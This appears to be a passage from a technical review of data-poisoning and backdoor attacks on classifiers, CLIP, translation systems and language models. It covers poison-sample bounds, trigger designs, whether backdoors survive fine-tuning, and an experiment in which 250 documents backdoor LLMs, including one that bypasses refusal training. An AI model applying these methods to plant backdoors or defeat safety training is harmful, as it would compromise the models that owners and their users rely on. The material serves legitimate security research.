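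To find the limit, write the labels as +1 and −1 and define a sample's margin as m = y(w·x), which is positive when the model is right. The dot product of w with the sample's gradient is −m/(1 + e^m). This is positive and has no upper bound when the model is wrong, and is negative but never below about −0.278 when the model is right. The minimum is −(m − 1), reached at m ≈ 1.278, where (m − 1)e^(m−1) = 1/e. Lu and colleagues write 0.278 as W(1/e), where W is Lambert's W function. Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, repeats the derivation with the same constant.

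Let G = w·g_c, the average of −m/(1 + e^m) over the clean data. If G is positive, the poison has to supply at least as much in the negative direction, so

ε ≥ G / 0.278.

Suppose the attacker wants weights that classify 80% of the clean samples correctly with a margin of 2 and the other 20% wrongly with a margin of −2. The correct samples contribute −0.238 each and the wrong ones 1.762. Then G = 0.8 × (−0.238) + 0.2 × 1.762 ≈ 0.162, so ε must be at least 0.58. With 10,000 clean samples, the attacker would have to add at least about 5,800, whatever pictures and labels they chose.

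If the same weights misclassified only 10% of the clean samples, G would be −0.038 and the formula would give no minimum. The result therefore offers little reassurance about backdoors. It gives a high minimum for weights that misclassify much of the clean data, but a backdoored model is supposed to classify clean data well. If the trigger lies in a direction where the clean data have no component, changing its weight doesn't affect the clean gradient.

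The minimum also doesn't limit the damage that smaller amounts of poison can do. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues chose target weights for a logistic regression model and calculated that producing them would require poison equal to at least 115% of the clean data. Poison equal to 3% could not produce those weights, but it still cut accuracy by 23 percentage points. Halving all the target weights leaves every predicted class unchanged, and it lowered the minimum from 115% to 54%. The minimum therefore applies to an exact set of weights, and many other sets may serve the attacker as well.

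The constant also grows with the number of classes. It is about 1.10 for ten classes and 4.42 for a thousand, which lowers the minimum by factors of 4 and 16 respectively. The bound is only a necessary condition when there are more than two classes or when a neural network learns its features. Least-squares regression has no such minimum, because a single extreme sample can have a gradient of any size.

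A zero gradient at the chosen weights also means only that training would stay there if it reached them. For example, if the clean gradient is zero at weights that include a backdoor, copies of clean samples satisfy the condition, but adding them would not plant the backdoor. Determining whether training reaches those weights requires following the training steps.

### Whether the count or the fraction decides

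Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one added sample can be enough. Their linear classifier minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y w·x),

where the first term keeps the weights small, the sum runs over all the training samples, and C sets the balance between the two. The labels are again +1 and −1. The loss on a sample falls to zero once its margin reaches 1.

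Suppose the third coordinate is zero in all the clean data, and the attacker adds the single sample (0, 0, r) with the label +1. The clean samples don't affect the third weight, so training chooses it by minimising ½w₃² + C max(0, 1 − r w₃). If r is greater than 1/√C, the minimum is at w₃ = 1/r, and the model has fully learned the poisoned sample. With C = 10 and r = 1/3, the third weight is 3, as in the worked example above. This result doesn't depend on the number of clean samples, so one poisoned sample would have the same effect among a hundred or a million. The model's answers on clean inputs would not change.

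In this linear case, one injected sample produces a backdoor that fully survives fine-tuning if neither the provider's clean data nor the owner's data use the trigger's direction, and the owner fine-tunes the provider's weights without weight decay.

This result, however, depends on whether the training loss sums or averages the losses of the samples. Peinemann and colleagues sum them, so a larger dataset does not change the weight of the poisoned sample relative to the term that keeps w small. Training programs for image networks usually average the losses instead, which divides each sample's weight relative to that term by the number of samples N. The attacker then needs k copies of its sample, with k/N greater than 1/(Cr²). For C = 10 and r = 3, that is 1.1% of the data, or about 111 samples in 10,000 and about 14,000 in a dataset the size of ImageNet. With the summed loss, one copy is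 enough for either dataset.

When clean data do use the trigger's direction, even the summed loss no longer makes the dataset's size irrelevant. The clean samples now pull on the same weights, and the single poisoned sample has to outweigh them all. Peinemann and colleagues prove that it succeeds if its length r satisfies

r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where n is the number of clean samples, R is the greatest length of any of them, and τ limits how closely any of them lines up with the trigger's direction. With τ = 0 this reduces to 1/√C. With n = 10,000, R = 1, τ = 0.05 and C = 1, the poisoned sample must be 500 times as long as the longest clean one. A photograph has a fixed range of pixel values, so no provider's collection could contain such an image. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in the tests that Peinemann and colleagues ran on real datasets, far weaker samples achieved complete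 success. They did not study whether a provider would notice the sample.

Their paper also reviews earlier theory, which is divided on whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their fraction of the dataset. One result concerns linear classifiers with d weights whose clean data occupy only part of the input space. The number of poisoned samples it requires grows with d + 1 and with the accuracy that the attacker wants from the backdoor, but not with the size of the clean dataset. A bound by Wang and colleagues instead limits the backdoor's error to roughly the model's error on the whole poisoned dataset divided by the fraction of poison. With an overall error of 0.001 and 1% poison, the limit is 0.1. With one poisoned sample in 10,000, it is 10, which is too high to rule anything out. The attack may still succeed at such small fractions, but the average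 error can't be used to tell whether it does.

Keeping the poisoned fraction of the training set fixed may not be enough to sustain an attack on overall accuracy. Lu tested two older attacks on a model that tells handwritten ones from sevens, with the poison kept at 3% of the training set. Both became less effective as the training set grew, even though the number of poisoned samples grew too. These attacks have to change predictions on ordinary inputs, which the clean data also influence, while a backdoor can use a direction that the clean data do not constrain. That difference would fit the finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for language models of several sizes, but the theorems for linear models do not predict that finding.

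### Where the linear account stops

Peinemann and colleagues extend their proof to networks of several layers with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The proof assumes that the layers are wide enough and that training does not move the weights too far from their random starting values. Like Lu and colleagues, they consider only a single training run, so neither paper examines what happens to the poison when the owner fine-tunes the model.

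The span argument is weaker in a real network. In fixed-feature transfer, the new last layer starts from random weights, so no weight like the 3 in the example carries over. The only thing that carries over is the shift the trigger causes in the extracted features, f(x with trigger) − f(x). If the owner's features never vary in the direction of that shift, the new layer's response to it stays at its random starting value, so the class the trigger pushes inputs towards is random.

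The owner may also have enough data to leave no direction free. The skin clinic has 3,000 photographs and only 512 features, so its data can span the whole feature space. Salman and colleagues tested planted triggers on datasets with at least 2,040 training images, which is also more than the 512 features of their main network. When the data span the space, fine-tuning can change the last layer's response to every direction. If a backdoor persists in this case, it is because the frozen layers still react to the trigger and the new layer gives that reaction some weight.

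Full fine-tuning changes several layers together. The gradient for a first-layer unit is still a multiple of the input, so the unit's response to an orthogonal trigger stays the same, but the layers above can change how they use that response. Suppose a unit has the weights (1, 0, 3) and feeds into the score with a weight of 1. When the unit is active, the trigger raises the score by 3. The unit also responds to the first coordinate, which the owner's data use, so fine-tuning might change its outgoing weight to −0.2. The trigger would then lower the score by 0.6.

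Image networks rarely leave a direction free, even in the first layer. In ResNet-18, the main network in the experiments by Salman and colleagues, each first-layer filter takes in patches of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers. One photograph contains thousands of such patches, so a few photographs are likely to span all 147 dimensions.

Most triggers will also overlap with ordinary features. A yellow square, for example, has edges and a colour that occur in many photographs. If the trigger in the linear example were (−2, 0, 1), it would also lower the first coordinate. This trigger raises the score by 1 under the provider's weights (1, 0.5, 3) but lowers it by 1 under the owner's weights (2, −1, 3). The orthogonal part still contributes 3, but fine-tuning has doubled the weight on the overlapping part, so the backdoor now pushes towards the opposite class.

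## Experiments with labelled images

The theory for linear models doesn't establish what happens in a real image network, so researchers have poisoned pretraining data, fine-tuned the resulting models and tested them. In the two sets of experiments that come closest to the threat model, Salman and colleagues altered photographs in ImageNet, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added pictures to it in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021) also added samples, but its learner adapts to new data without fine-tuning on labels. In two older studies, *BadNets* and *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019), the attacker trains the pretrained model, so the results are closer to an upper limit.

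| Study | Added or altered samples | Labels | Who ran the pretraining | Owner's data | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | Altered | Correct, left unchanged | An honest provider | Clean | Right answers that the trigger turns wrong |
| Mehra and colleagues | Added | Wrong in the main tests | The victim, in a single run | Clean but unlabelled | Lower accuracy on the new kind of data |
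| Liu and colleagues | Added | Chosen by the attacker | An honest provider in the main tests | Clean | False detections of a chosen class |
| *BadNets* | Added | Chosen by the attacker | The attacker | Clean | Lower accuracy when the trigger is present |
| Yao and colleagues | Neither, since the attacker retrains the model | Chosen by the attacker | The attacker | Clean | Triggered inputs assigned to a chosen class |

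Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, such as the ResNet family, so the results are weaker evidence about newer vision models, many of which are transformers.

### A yellow square on ImageNet's dogs

Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto some of ImageNet's dog photographs without changing the labels. If the 118 dog classes are of average size, they contain about 151,000 photographs, and 10% of those would be about 15,000, or 1.2% of the dataset. Because the square appears only on dogs, a network can learn to associate it with dogs in general, but not with one breed.

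The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on the altered dataset and another on clean ImageNet, then transferred both to other tasks. The tasks came from a list of 11 public datasets that includes flowers, food, cars and aircraft. None of the training pictures for these tasks contained the square.

With fixed-feature transfer, the square caused more errors in models pretrained on the altered dataset than in models pretrained on clean ImageNet, on every task tested. With full fine-tuning, the difference was smaller but still present. Salman and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported attack success rates in bar charts without printed values, so it is clearer that there was a difference than how large it was.

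In fixed-feature transfer, they froze the weights but let the network update the running averages it uses to rescale its features, so the feature extractor was not completely fixed. In full fine-tuning, they used the same settings as for training the last layer alone. Training longer or at a higher learning rate might change the features more and weaken the backdoor further.

The result for full fine-tuning may also depend on the network. Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with several other standard architectures and transferred each to CIFAR-10. The backdoor carried over with every architecture when the features were fixed. When they trained all the weights, every other architecture appeared more robust than ResNet-18, the network used in their main experiments. The evidence that this kind of poison carries over to an owner's model is therefore much stronger for fixed features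 than for full fine-tuning.

### More poison did not produce more transfer

Salman and colleagues also varied the number of photographs with the square. As expected, the provider's model became more sensitive to the trigger as that number rose. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate showed no clear trend with the number of triggered photographs, but the backdoor still transferred when only a small part of the dataset had the square.

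One possible explanation is that more triggered photographs would strengthen the connection between the square and the dog classes in the layer that the owner discards. The owner keeps only the features' reaction to the square, which may need few examples to develop. Salman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Whatever the cause, an attacker could not rely on adding more samples to increase the harm to owners. A provider also could not judge the danger to owners by testing its own model, because a weak reaction in that model might still become a problem after transfer.

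The smallest number of samples needed for the attack to work remains uncertain. Salman and colleagues write that "just a few images" in the pretraining data can be enough, but they report the amounts as percentages, and even 0.1% of ImageNet is 1,281 images.

Even when the owner's data had the square on random pictures from every class, the backdoor partly survived fixed-feature transfer, probably because the new last layer can only reweight the features it receives. If the square changes features that are also needed to recognise the owner's classes, the layer can't cancel the square's effect completely and still classify well. Full fine-tuning, which removed the backdoor, can change the features themselves.

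### Would adding dogs have the same effect?

An attacker who can only add samples to ImageNet, not alter its existing photographs, could inject clean-label poison by submitting new dog photographs with squares on them under their correct labels.

Adding photographs and altering existing ones give similar proportions of dog photographs with squares at small budgets. If the attacker adds 15,100 new dog photographs with squares to the 151,000 clean ones, about 9.1% of all dog photographs have a square, compared with 10% if the attacker alters 15,100 of the originals. In both cases, every photograph with a square shows a dog. The extra photographs raise the dogs' share of the dataset from 11.8% to 12.8%, which is unlikely to matter much.

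However, the added photographs would have to be new. If the attacker added copies of ImageNet's own dog photographs with squares on them, the training set would also contain each photograph without the square, under the same label. The network could classify the copy from what it had learned about the original, so it would be less likely to learn to rely on the square.

The two methods differ more at larger budgets. Adding a square to half the existing dog photographs leaves only 75,500 clean ones. To reach the same proportion by injection, the attacker would have to add 151,000 photographs with the square, equal to 11.8% of ImageNet, and all the original clean ones would remain. Results from experiments that altered a large share of the dog photographs would therefore overstate what injection can do.

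### Patterns that need no sticker

Other experiments by Salman and colleagues used ordinary features of photographs as the trigger. In one, every dog in the pretraining data appeared with a person and no cat did. They then fine-tuned the model on photographs of cats and dogs without people, so the trigger was absent from the fine-tuning data, much as it is from the owner's data in the span argument. With both methods of transfer, the final model was still biased towards "dog" when they tested it on photographs with people in them.

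Another experiment used 10,000 photographs of faces, which the model had to classify as young or old. The pretraining data contained 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. The link the model learned between age and gender remained after both methods of transfer, even when the owner's fine-tuning data was balanced, with 2,500 faces from each of the four groups.

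These biases would be hard to create by injection. An attacker who started with 10,000 faces, 2,500 in each group, would have to add 15,000 more (7,500 old men and 7,500 young women) to reach the same four-to-one imbalance.

Biases can transfer from a pretrained model even when nobody has tampered with the pretraining set. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and a network trained on it learns to respond to the pattern of the wire. Salman and colleagues laid this pattern over test images from CIFAR-10, which has no fence class. Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 then predicted one particular class far too often, whether or not their ImageNet features were kept fixed, while models trained on CIFAR-10 alone did not. A yellow disc, which ImageNet models associate with tennis balls, had a similar effect.

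A single class is about 0.1% of ImageNet, so these results suggest that a modest number of correctly labelled pictures can teach a model to react to a pattern even after full fine-tuning. But almost every picture in a fence class shows a fence as its main subject, whereas a network trained on dogs with added squares can learn many features of the dogs instead of the squares. An attacker may also find a usable pattern in a clean model, without any poisoning.

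### Wrong labels where the victim has no right ones

Mehra and colleagues tested the attacker's basic method, adding mislabelled samples to a clean training set. They studied unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a learner has labelled pictures from a source domain and unlabelled pictures from a target domain that has the same classes but looks different. An example is learning to read handwritten digits from labelled photographs of house numbers.

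The learner trains on both sets together. It learns to classify the labelled pictures while adjusting its features until they are similar for both kinds of picture. If this works, handwritten twos end up close to house-number twos in the feature space, and the learner labels the handwritten twos correctly.

The attacker added poisoned samples to the labelled set, equal in number to 10% of the target set. Each poisoned digit had the label of the next digit, so a one was labelled as a two. In one version the mislabelled digits came from the source domain, and in the other from the target domain. The results for DANN, a widely used adaptation method, show how much this choice matters. The figures are percentage accuracy on the target domain.

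| Source and target | No poison | Mislabelled source pictures | Mislabelled target pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) to handwritten digits (MNIST) | 78.05 | 70.26 | 1.46 |
| MNIST to a colour version of it (MNIST-M) | 76.22 | 69.98 | 0.48 |
| MNIST to another handwritten set (USPS) | 92.17 | 93.44 | 0.97 |
| USPS to MNIST | 92.73 | 92.08 | 5.83 |

Mislabelled source pictures have little effect because many correctly labelled pictures of the same kind contradict them. If a few house-number pictures of the digit 1 are labelled "two", the source set still contains far more that are labelled "one".

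The mislabelled target pictures are the only target pictures with labels, so no correct labels in that domain counteract them. To fit the attacker's labels, the model has to place handwritten 1s near house-number 2s. Unlabelled handwritten 1s look the same, so the model places them there too. The step that makes the two domains look alike then matches the wrong classes with each other. Accuracy fell far below the 10% that random guessing would give because the model could still tell digits apart but had learned to give them the attacker's labels.

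Mehra and colleagues found the same contrast with three other adaptation methods on digits. They also tried to disguise the poison by mixing a faint copy of a target picture into a source picture. With MCD, another adaptation method, a mixture containing 10% of the target picture cut accuracy on USPS from 89.96% to 6.75%. DANN resisted a mixture of the same strength on that task, with 91.84% accuracy. The labels in these tests were still wrong, so a person checking the digits could have caught the errors.

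In a separate test, the labels were correct and the attacker tried to make the model misclassify a single chosen digit, with 1% of the data poisoned. When the attacker could make only small changes to the pictures, altering target pictures worked considerably better than altering source pictures.

The 10% poison budget in the main tests can be misleading, because it is a percentage of the target set's size. On a second benchmark, of office objects, one target set was about five times as large as the source sets used with it, so the poison was roughly half the size of the clean source data. At that level, even mislabelled source pictures were effective, and reduced DANN's accuracy from 64.67% to 44.31% in one case.

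The office experiments also started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the attacker poisoned only the later adaptation. With mislabelled target pictures, DANN's accuracy fell from 84.06% to 59.83% on one task, a much smaller loss than on the digits. Mehra and colleagues attribute the difference to the pretrained features, which change slowly. A provider that trains from random weights would not have this protection, because an attack would affect the features while they are still forming.

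The large losses on digits are a poor guide to the harm an owner would suffer, because the skin clinic fine-tunes on correctly labelled images, which the victims in this study lacked. The experiment is more useful for understanding the provider's side, since it suggests that wrong labels should have the most influence on kinds of picture that are rare in the provider's clean data, where few correct labels counteract them. Domain adaptation experiments can't show how much of that influence would survive the clinic's own training.

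### From a classifier to an object detector

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing the full sequence of poisoned pretraining and clean fine-tuning. They added 1,300 pictures to ImageNet, all labelled as one target class, usually "banana", and trained a ResNet-50 on the combined set as normal. The poison made up only 0.1% of the dataset. But no clean ImageNet class has more than 1,300 pictures, so 50% to 64% of the pictures labelled "banana" were poison.

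The owner in this study uses the pretrained network for object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in a picture and naming it. The attack succeeds if the finished detector draws a box around the trigger and labels it "banana". This test is stricter than the one Salman and colleagues used.

Ordinary backdoors rarely carried over from the classifier to the detector built on it, even with a frozen feature extractor. When Liu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data with a simple patch, using the *BadNets* method, the classifier gave the target answer for 81.75% of triggered pictures, but the detector falsely detected a banana in only 0.01% of tests. Six other known attacks succeeded on at least 96% of triggered pictures in the classifier, but never on more than 9.37% in the ImageNet detector, even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data.

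The likely reason is that a classifier labels the whole image, whereas a detector has to treat the trigger as an object. During ordinary poisoning, the network is trained on images of the trigger against many backgrounds and learns to associate the combination of trigger and background with the target class. It may not recognise the trigger alone as a banana.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave the trigger some of the colours and textures of the target class, since the early layers of a network respond to such features whatever the task. They also placed the trigger by itself on a white background, so that the network had nothing else to associate with the label. The resulting backdoor caused false detections of bananas in 88.20% of tests on ImageNet detection. When they placed the same trigger on ordinary photographs during pretraining, the rate was 20.35%.

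The backdoor also carried over to COCO, a separate dataset of everyday scenes. Success rates for four target classes ranged from 86.64% to 99.00% in detection, and from 88.90% to 99.60% in instance segmentation, where the model marks the exact pixels of each object. The detectors' accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. COCO has classes for all four targets, so the owner's training could attach the old features to the matching label, as with the whippets in the pet insurer's model.

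The main results would be more convincing if they included a clean model for comparison, because the trigger has a banana's texture and even a clean network might react to it. A later experiment on a larger network includes one. A detector built on clean weights produced false bananas in only 0.70% of tests, which suggests that texture alone does not explain the high rates in detection. But the clean classifier in the same experiment reached a success rate of 100%, so success in classification is poor evidence of a backdoor with this trigger.

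A provider that asked people whether each picture showed a banana would probably reject the poisoned pictures, because they show one pattern on a blank background.

The main results also depend on the owner freezing the feature extractor. When Liu and colleagues also trained the extractor's later layers on the detection data, the attack's success rate fell from 88.20% to below 20% after six passes over the data. They kept the earliest layers frozen throughout, and concluded that full fine-tuning on the owner's data can remove the poison.

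A test on driving scenes gave similar evidence that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, though it no longer worked reliably. Two models that locate cars in three dimensions, fine-tuned from poisoned ImageNet networks, produced the false detections in 11.86% and 10.40% of tests. Models built on clean networks produced none.

Liu and colleagues also report success rates of 52.9% and 55.6% for two large transformer models. They did not pretrain the models on poisoned data because of the cost. Instead, the attacker fine-tuned a clean pretrained model on poisoned images and released the altered version, so this is weight poisoning rather than injection.

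### Earlier attacks by whoever trains the model

The transfer experiment in *BadNets* is the best-known early evidence that a backdoor can survive a change of task. The attacker trained a network on three classes of American traffic signs, adding copies of the pictures that carried a trigger and a wrong label. A user then adapted the network to five classes of Swedish signs, keeping the convolutional layers, which extract the features, and retraining the three layers after them from scratch on clean pictures.

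The backdoored Swedish model classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. The accuracy of a model built on a clean American network fell from 72.7% to 70.2%. The trigger therefore reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the backdoored model and 2.5 in the clean one, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the drop.

The paper's headline figure is higher, at 25%. It matches a version in which the attacker found the neurons that respond to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20. Accuracy on triggered signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the clean model's 70.2%. An attacker who only adds samples to a provider's dataset can't change the weights this way, so the drop from 74.9% to 61.6% is the fairer comparison.

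The American and Swedish models have different classes, and *BadNets* counts any wrong answer as a success. Yao and colleagues wanted the trigger to produce a particular class, one that the provider's model did not have. Suppose the provider's model recognises celebrities. The attacker expects a company to adapt it to recognise employees, and wants the adapted model to identify strangers who wear the trigger as one of those employees.

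The attacker collects some pictures of that employee and retrains the pretrained model. The aim is for a triggered picture of anyone to produce nearly the same features as a picture of the employee. If g stands for the layers that the owner will freeze, T(x) for a picture with the trigger and e for a picture of the employee, then

g(T(x)) ≈ g(e).

The attacker then restores the original last layer, so the released model has no class for the employee and does not reveal the target. The model now contains a latent backdoor, which the company completes when it adds the employee as a class and trains new final layers on real photographs. A photograph of a stranger with the trigger produces nearly the same features as a photograph of the employee, so the new layers tend to give both the same label.

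Yao and colleagues tested the attack on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. It succeeded on 96.6% of triggered digits and on all triggered pictures in the other three tasks, although the attacker had at most 50 pictures of the target. With one picture, average success ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. The accuracy of the owner's model on clean pictures stayed close to normal for digits, traffic signs and irises, but for faces it was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for a model built on clean weights.

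The attack gets around the missing class, but only because the attacker can compare features directly during training and can add a class and remove it before release, which an outsider cannot do. The experiments by Yao and colleagues therefore show that a missing class does not rule out a targeted backdoor, but they do not estimate how many added samples it would take, or whether any number would be enough.

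The attack also relies on the owner leaving the relevant layers frozen, which the attacker can encourage in the model's instructions. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites a drop in success from 99% to 0% when the owner trains every layer. But full fine-tuning is not a dependable defence against an attacker with this much control. The same paper shows that someone who trains a vision encoder (a model that turns pictures into features) can plant a dormant backdoor that activates when the owner fine-tunes the whole model on clean data.

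## Experiments with captions, translations and language model corpora

The image experiments leave open how few samples an attacker needs and how reliably the effect survives full fine-tuning. Researchers have studied both questions using photographs with captions, sentences with translations, instructions with answers, and plain text from the web. Captions, translations and answers are labels only in a looser sense, and plain text has no labels.

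### What takes the place of a label

A caption describes a photograph, much as a class label does. CLIP, a widely used model that learns from captions, has two networks. The image encoder f turns a photograph a into a list of numbers, and the text encoder g turns a caption b into a list of the same length. Training raises the similarity of f(a) and g(b) when the caption belongs to the photograph, and lowers it when it doesn't. CLIP can then classify new photographs without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the class whose description is most similar to the photograph.

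Captions don't come from a fixed list, so an attacker could write about benign lesions even though ImageNet has no such class. But a false caption is less certain to work than a false label. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) points out that a classifier can fit a wrong label only by changing its output for the image. CLIP can also fit a false caption by changing how the text encoder represents the words, which leaves the image encoder unchanged.

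In translation, the label is the whole translated sentence. In instruction tuning, which trains a language model on requests paired with good answers, the label is the answer. If the request is to judge whether a film review is favourable, the answer "positive" is an ordinary class label. An open question has many acceptable answers, and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes this setting as having "no ground-truth labels". A checker then has no clear standard for telling clean-label poison from dirty-label poison.

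Raw pretraining text has no separate labels. The model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so the text serves as both input and answer, and an attacker who gets a document into the collection controls both for that document. Studies of language models are therefore useful evidence about how much poison an attack needs and whether its effects survive later training, but they can't show how well an attack works when somebody else assigns or checks the labels.

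### How many samples an attacker needs

Carlini and Terzis injected false image-caption pairs into a collection of 3 million captioned photographs. Their easiest attack targeted a single photograph. When they added three poisoned pairs, zero-shot classification among 1,000 classes put that photograph in the attacker's chosen class in 40% of trials. The poisoned pairs contained the target photograph, so the model could memorise it.

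A backdoor has to work on any photograph, and it required more poisoned samples. It succeeded about half the time with 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) altered existing pairs in the same collection, and their backdoor succeeded 98.1% of the time with 300 pairs and 95.26% with only 75. The two teams used different training settings and captions. The number of poisoned samples needed can therefore vary even on one dataset.

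In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) report that as few as 100 poisoned examples can corrupt a language model. In their main tests, they tried to make the model treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as favourable. They added 20 to 400 poisoned examples to a training set of ten tasks with about 500 examples each, so 100 examples were about 2% of the set, which is a large share for an outsider to contribute.

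They then tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training set, such as detecting insults and hate speech. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly 100% of the unfavourable texts that contained the name, while their accuracy on other texts did not change. These figures are for poisoned samples with wrong answers, but the attack also worked with correct ones. They did not train the models further before the test, so the experiment does not show whether the poisoned association survives further training. It does show that the association can spread to tasks with different answers, which is part of what an attacker needs when the owner's classes differ from the provider's.

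Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the largest experiments on how many poisoned samples an attack needs, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but they saw no success with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, about 22 times less, but had much the same effect on both.

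### Counts, fractions and contradictory data

Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned samples, rather than their share of the data, determines whether an attack succeeds. Their fine-tuning experiments support this conclusion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned samples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. Bansal and colleagues used 1,500 poisoned pairs in datasets ranging from 500,000 to 3 million pairs. The success rate stayed near 99%, although a rate this close to the maximum could hide differences in the attack's strength.

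The results of Carlini and Terzis fit this conclusion less well. Three poisoned pairs in a collection of 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 pairs in a second collection, of 15 million photographs, succeeded 20% of the time. The poisoned fraction was the same in both. If only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, 15 should have done at least as well as three. Some of the gap may be chance, since the rates come from only 32 models, and the collections also differ in content.

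A better explanation of the whole pattern is that clean data weaken poison mainly when they contradict it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*. They poisoned German-to-English translation systems to make them mistranslate a chosen phrase, for example by rendering the German for "immigrant" as "illegal immigrant". They counted an attack as successful when the system produced the exact false translation.

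When the training data had no correct translations of the phrase, an attack with 32 poisoned pairs among about 200,000 succeeded at least 65% of the time. Adding 16 correct translations of "immigrant" roughly doubled the number of poisoned pairs needed for a success rate of 80%. When Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of poisoned and correct translations, the attack succeeded more often as both numbers grew, so the ratio alone did not determine the success rate either.

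They also trained a much larger system, the winner of a 2019 translation competition, on 29.6 million pairs, of which 6,356 contained the correct translation of "immigrant".

| Poisoned pairs added | Share of the training data | False translations |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.002% | 0.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.007% | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% |

The attack needed far more poisoned pairs than in the small system, so the number required was not constant. The two systems differ in the size of their training data and in the number of correct translations it contained, and the experiment can't show which difference was responsible. But the attack became effective at around the point where the number of poisoned pairs was a sizeable fraction of the number of correct ones, though still a tiny fraction of all the data.

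This also helps to explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. The clean data they added were ordinary, harmless requests. The examples that counteract the poison are harmful requests answered with a refusal, and there were always as many of these as poisoned examples. The extra clean data were therefore unlikely to weaken the backdoor.

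These experiments suggest that a provider of labelled images would gain little protection against a yellow-square backdoor by collecting another million photographs, unless some of them contained something like yellow squares. This is an inference from other kinds of data, but it agrees with the result for linear models, where one poisoned sample can be enough if the clean data have no component in the trigger's direction.

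### Why fine-tuning appeared to erase a backdoor in CLIP

Bansal and colleagues then trained their poisoned models further on clean data. Their results seem to conflict with the ImageNet experiments, in which Salman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning weakened a backdoor but did not remove it. The provider's data here were 3 million captioned photographs, of which 1,500 carried a trigger and, in most versions, a false caption about bananas. The attack counted as a success when the model classified a triggered photograph of something else as "banana". These are the results for a visible patch, with accuracy measured on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

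| Clean training after the poisoned pretraining | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 19.06% |
| 100,000 captioned photographs, matching images to captions as before | 99.8% | 18.49% |
| 100,000 captioned photographs, with images and captions trained separately | 0.9% | 13.05% |
| 5,000 labelled photographs | 0% | 12.43% |
| 10,000 labelled photographs | 0% | 21.88% |
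| 50,000 labelled photographs | 0% | 40.86% |

Three other triggers behaved similarly. One resembled clean-label poison, because the patch appeared only on photographs whose captions already mentioned bananas. This trigger succeeded 83.58% of the time after pretraining, 70.12% after more training with captions, and 0.17% after fine-tuning on 50,000 labelled photographs.

Heavy forgetting is one likely reason for the zeros. The pretrained model had an accuracy of only 19%, so its encoder had much to learn from the labelled photographs and little worth preserving. Fine-tuning on the 50,000 photographs took about 7,800 steps, at ten times the learning rate of the two runs with captions. The run that trained images and captions separately gives clearer evidence of forgetting, because the backdoor almost disappeared and the model's ordinary accuracy also fell by about a third. Bansal and colleagues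 attribute both losses to the model forgetting how images and captions correspond.

The accuracy after supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The model trained on 5,000 photographs reached 12.43%, which is lower than the original model's accuracy without any fine-tuning, and no owner would want to deploy it. But it had only five photographs for each of 1,000 classes, which would produce a poor classifier even if the encoder had forgotten nothing. The encoder probably did forget something, but the accuracy figures don't measure how much.

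Different measures of success explain at least part of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues counted only "banana" answers as successes, so a trigger that made the fine-tuned model answer "lemon" would leave the table above at 0%, though Salman and colleagues would count it as a success. The image encoder had learned to place triggered photographs near the caption about bananas, but fine-tuning on clean labelled data would link that part of the feature space to the new "banana" class only if the encoder also placed photographs of real bananas there.

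Measurements inside the encoder suggest that some reaction to the trigger remained after fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between the features of photographs with and without a blended trigger, where 0 means the features point in the same direction. The average distance was 0.4 in a clean model, 1.62 in the poisoned one and 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning. A clean model given the same fine-tuning would be a better baseline, since fine-tuning might make any model more sensitive to a blended pattern. So the figure of 0.71 is only a reason to doubt that the trigger had become harmless.

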